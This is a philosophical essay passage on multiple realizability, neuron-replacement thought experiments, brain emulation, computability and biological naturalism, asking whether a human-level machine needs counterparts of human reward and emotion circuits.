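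Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro (2016) set a stricter test for multiple realizability, requiring two mechanisms to do the same job in relevantly different ways. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't pass, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. A corkscrew with a lever and one with a pair of wings might pass. Polger and Shapiro think the burden of proof is on defenders of multiple realizability. The evidence is hard to interpret. In a well-known experiment, Mriganka Sur's laboratory rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing system, and the animals later used their auditory cortex to see. But the rerouted cortex had also developed some of the structure of visual cortex, so its mechanism may not have been very different from that of normal vision.

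Cao argues that functions constrain materials more than Putnam supposed. Holding a door open is a simple function, and almost anything heavy can do it. A brain cell does many things at once, and a substitute has to do all of them together. Cao applies this argument to the whole range of mental states that an animal has in ordinary life. For a narrow ability under restricted conditions, fewer properties matter, and Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about building it in another material. Cao cites artificial networks that recognise objects as one success.

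Cao also warns against treating the same answer as evidence of the same process. A chess move is the same whether a person makes it by hand or a program displays it on a screen, but the person and the program may have found it in different ways. A chatbot's success therefore doesn't prove that it has a human kind of mind, though this matters much less to someone who only wants the right answer.

If a value signal can exist in very different materials, evidence from brains applies to machines only as far as the two share the mechanism that explains it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim illustrated this problem with jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Tests on jadeite alone don't support conclusions about all jade. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Kim argued that physicalists who accept multiple realizability must either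 deny that mental types have causal effects of their own or identify them with physical types. As with jade, if human and machine "value signals" have little in common beyond the name, we can infer little from Elliot's case about what a machine would lose without one.

### Replacing one dopamine cell

Suppose surgeons replace a single dopamine cell in the woman's midbrain with a tiny device. The simplest device copies only the cell's firing. It receives the same inputs and produces an electrical pulse whenever the cell would have fired, with the same bursts and pauses. But it has no effect on her learning, because the cells in her striatum respond to dopamine, not to pulses in a wire.

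The next version therefore has to release dopamine. In a rat, one of these cells can have more than 100,000 release points, and estimates for people exceed a million. The device must release dopamine at the right points and then clear it away, or the signal will linger after the event that caused it. It must also sense the dopamine already around it and release less when there is plenty, as the cell does. Copying the cell's firing perfectly would not be enough, because acetylcholine from other neurons in the striatum can make the ends of dopamine fibres release dopamine when the cell body hasn't fired.

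Metabolism adds further requirements. Cells use a molecule called ATP as fuel, but neurons and glia, the supporting cells around them, also respond to it as a signal. They respond to adenosine too, which forms when ATP breaks down. Dopamine affects blood vessels as well as neurons. The original cell would also have gained and lost connections over the years as the woman learned. A battery-powered device with fixed connections would do none of this unless engineers added each effect. Cao has such details in mind when describing the brain's metabolism and information processing as "inextricably intertwined".

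How much of this the device needs depends on what has to stay the same. Caffeine works mainly by blocking receptors for adenosine, so if the woman must react to coffee exactly as she used to, the device may have to take part in adenosine signalling. If she only has to learn which café serves the best coffee, it may be enough for the device to release dopamine at roughly the right times and places. For a machine that learns about cafés without a human brain attached, a stored number could be enough.

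The requirements also change as engineers replace more cells. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines gradually replacing brain cells with chips, and notes that two neighbouring chips can use a digital connection instead of exchanging chemicals. Only chips at the edge of the artificial region still have to exchange chemicals with living cells. That removes much of the difficulty with dopamine release, but the chips still need to account for what the chemicals did. If dopamine spreads through the tissue and affects cells some distance away, something has to calculate how far it would have spread.

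Such calculations can take a lot of computation. Simulations of individual molecules typically advance about two femtoseconds at a time, so a single millisecond takes around 500 billion steps. Cao argues that demands like these could make some simulations physically impossible in the time and space available, even if they are possible in theory. But it may not be necessary to simulate every molecule. Chalmers thinks that copying the brain neuron by neuron would probably preserve its behaviour, and that a coarser copy might too. Cao and Chalmers disagree about how much of a cell's detail matters, and physicalism doesn't settle the question, because all of those details are physical.

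### What gradual replacement is meant to prove

In Chalmers's thought experiment about experience, surgeons replace his neurons with chips, one at a time, until none are left. Each chip does exactly what the neuron did, so his behaviour never changes. If the final silicon version has no experience, his experience either vanished suddenly or faded gradually.

A sudden loss would mean that replacing one neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. If experience faded gradually, there would be a person partway through the change, whom he calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe says he sees bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only pale pink and murky brown. He reasons perfectly well but is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that the experience would probably not fade at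 all.

A second version concerns whether the silicon system might have different experiences. If it saw blue where Chalmers sees red, then two stages of the replacement would have to produce noticeably different experiences while differing in no more than a tenth of the brain. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth beside the original and add a switch between them. Each flick would change his experience from red to blue or back, but he would never notice, because his thoughts would continue exactly as before.

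Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the brain's organisation hasn't changed, so there would be nothing in it to make up those new thoughts. Another objection is that the patient's reports are worthless as evidence, because the chips guarantee he will make them whether or not he feels anything. Chalmers accepts that his arguments are not proof.

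The argument doesn't show that machines can match human performance, because it assumes this from the start. Chalmers says his principle would be unaffected if no chip could do what a neuron does, since it concerns only systems that have the same organisation. Mogensen makes a related point in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. The principle is consistent with every conscious system having neurons and glia, if the laws of nature prevent other materials from having the right organisation. The thought experiment concerns what the woman would feel if engineers had built a working replacement for the dopamine circuit, so it can't establish that they could build one.

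### Emulation and evolution

Fifteen years later, Chalmers gave two arguments that do concern performance. He defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour to keep consciousness out of the discussion.

Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. An emulated brain would count as AI, so he concludes that there will be AI unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. He allows centuries for this to happen.

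Most objections are to one of these steps. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that the machine doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. If Penrose is right, engineers might build a device that uses the same quantum processes. That reply supports the claim that some artificial system could match people, but not the claim that a computer could.

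The evolution argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Chalmers acknowledges that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck or an immensely long history that nobody could repeat, but he still finds the argument persuasive at first sight. One reason for caution is that we would observe evolution's success here even if such successes were extremely rare, because only a planet where it succeeded would have anyone to make the argument.

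Chalmers's arguments from brain emulation and evolution don't help much in deciding whether a machine needs reward and emotion circuits. An emulation of a whole brain includes an emulated hypothalamus and emulated dopamine cells, so if it worked, it would have very close counterparts of the human circuits. Evolution likewise built human intelligence in animals that already had drives. Chalmers lists machine learning and direct programming as other routes, and those could lead to a machine with a quite different design, but his two arguments rely on brains and animals that we know have these circuits.

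Emulation is also limited as a way to exceed human intelligence, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Chalmers suggests that engineers might run emulations on faster hardware, in large groups or with deliberate changes. Anyone changing an emulation to improve it would have to decide whether to keep its fear of failure or its reluctance to repeat a losing bet, and the emulation argument doesn't help with that decision.

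### Must physical processes be computable?

Physicalism does not imply that a computer can reproduce every physical process, including those in the brain. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, manipulates a finite set of symbols by following a finite set of rules. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a 2025 paper by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, distinguishes two claims about such machines. The modest claim is that they can compute any function that a physical system can compute, while the bolder one is that everything a physical system does is computable. Seth's position is compatible with the modest claim, but he finds the bolder one unconvincing. Both remain conjectures.

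He gives several reasons why a brain might do things that a Turing machine can't do exactly. Some quantities in the brain, such as electric fields, may vary continuously, while a digital computer has to round them. Some processes are random, and others are chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start leads to a large difference later. Timing also matters in a brain, whereas only the order of the steps matters in a Turing machine.

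These are good reasons to doubt that a computer could predict exactly what a particular woman will think next Tuesday, but a machine doesn't need to do that to be intelligent. Weather models produce realistic storms even though they can't predict the weather a month ahead. If random noise in the woman's neurons had been slightly different this morning, she might have remembered another fact or chosen another word, but she would have been no less intelligent. A copy whose errors were smaller than that noise, and didn't build up in one direction, should keep her abilities even though its thoughts would soon differ from hers.

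An emulation that ran a thousand times too slowly could still prove a theorem, but it couldn't catch a ball or hold a conversation. Speed and cost are practical constraints, so they bear on the premise that engineers can feasibly build the organisation. For the argument about computability to establish a limit on performance, someone would have to identify an ability that depends on an uncomputable process and show that no approximation is good enough. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence that neurons do anything uncomputable.

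### Does consciousness need biology?

The strongest recent arguments for the importance of biology concern experience. Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, asks in the title of a 2025 paper whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, he distinguishes the roles that computational processes play from the biological mechanisms, or "realizers", that fill those roles. Similarly, many chemicals used in sleeping pills can fill the role of putting someone to sleep, but one of them may also leave a bitter taste, which isn't part of that role. Block suggests that consciousness may depend on what fills the role in a brain, so a machine could perform all the same computations without being conscious.

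Part of Block's case is that all the systems we are sure are conscious process information with electrical signals that turn into chemical ones and back again. But those systems also share many features that nobody thinks are essential, such as having evolved on Earth, so their shared chemistry may be irrelevant too. A functionalist can also object that the biological mechanisms are themselves computational, only at a smaller scale. Block admits that this is open to dispute but holds that at a small enough scale the mechanisms are no longer computational. Chalmers's thought experiment raises a further problem, because if the material matters, experience could fade or change during the replacement without the person noticing.

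Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, contrasts Block's and Cao's views of why biology matters. Block holds that biology contributes something to consciousness beyond its function, which would allow an unconscious machine to behave exactly like a person. Cao holds that biology matters because it performs functions that other materials can't. A machine made of something else would then lack some of the brain's functions, and that could affect what it does. Cao's argument is therefore the more serious challenge to anyone who expects a silicon copy of a whole human mind.

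Seth defends a form of biological naturalism on which only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He thinks people expect AI to become conscious partly because they associate consciousness with language and other abilities they consider specially human. He also challenges computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, need particular materials, and consciousness might be such a function. But he doesn't rule out conscious artificial systems. He thinks they become more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing, and he allows for life that isn't based on carbon.

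Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers this view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness but objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have them without being alive, life itself wouldn't be the requirement. Defenders of the biological view also often point out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Nobody has a test that could decide whether consciousness is like addition in this respect.

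For most intellectual abilities, it is much clearer that a simulation can have the real ability. A proof from a simulated mathematician is a proof, and a simulated driver connected to a real car can be judged by whether the car stays on the road. Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness, so his argument would limit performance only if some ability required consciousness. He mentions that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence, but he doesn't name an ability that a machine couldn't have without it.

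In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith traces cognition to the activity that keeps living things alive, and subjective experience to cognition in creatures with a metabolism. This is a plausible account of how minds arose on Earth, but a machine may not have to follow the same route. The same objection applies to Man and Damasio's argument about vulnerable bodies.

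### A machine without the circuits

If all three premises of the original argument are true, engineers could build a machine with the same organisation as a human brain, including counterparts of its reward and emotion circuits, and this machine could do what people do. The necessity claim is about a machine without such counterparts, and the argument doesn't show whether that machine could do the same.

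Clocks provide a simple parallel. A plastic copy of a pendulum clock, with every part in its place, will keep time, and removing the pendulum will stop it from doing so. Neither result shows whether every clock needs a pendulum, and a quartz watch keeps better time without one. But a quartz watch does have a crystal that vibrates at a steady rate, so there may be a more general requirement, such as a regular oscillation, that both designs meet in different ways. One has to study timekeeping to discover that requirement, because knowing that clocks are physical isn't enough to identify it.

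Philosophers have described a machine that behaves like a person but only looks up what to do next. In Pelczar's version of this example, called Blockhead after Block, who devised the original, a computer controls a human body with a huge set of spreadsheets. At each moment it finds the current sensory input in the first column, produces the movement in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. If the sheets are correct, the body behaves just as its owner would have, although nothing in the computer calculates a value or registers a surprise.

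Most functionalists would say that Blockhead has no mind, because its internal organisation is wrong. Pelczar disagrees, arguing that cognitive properties depend only on how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. On his view, any machine with the right inputs and outputs could have human cognition, with or without a counterpart of the dopamine circuit. Whichever view is right, if Blockhead is logically possible, then reward and emotion circuits are not logically necessary for human-level behaviour.

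Blockhead could never exist, though. With only 20 possible inputs at each step, the sheets would have to cover about 10¹³⁰ histories after 100 steps, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Whoever filled in the sheets would also need to know what the woman would choose in every situation, so the spreadsheets would contain her preferences even though the machine evaluated nothing. The necessity claim is therefore worth discussing only for machines with limited memory, time and experience. Such a machine can't store an answer for every situation, so it must have some way to work out which options are better. This is a reason to expect some kind of value estimate, but it depends on the size of the problem, not on whether minds are physical.

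A working emulation of a human brain would allow much better-controlled versions of brain-damage studies. Researchers could switch off the emulated dopamine cells without cutting any passing fibres, then compare runs from the same moment with and without those cells. They could also switch the cells off at the emulated equivalent of birth, before the emulation had learned anything (if it might have experiences, this would be as serious ethically as doing it to a child). If the emulation then failed to learn, that would be excellent evidence that human thinking depends on these circuits, though not that every capable machine needs them.
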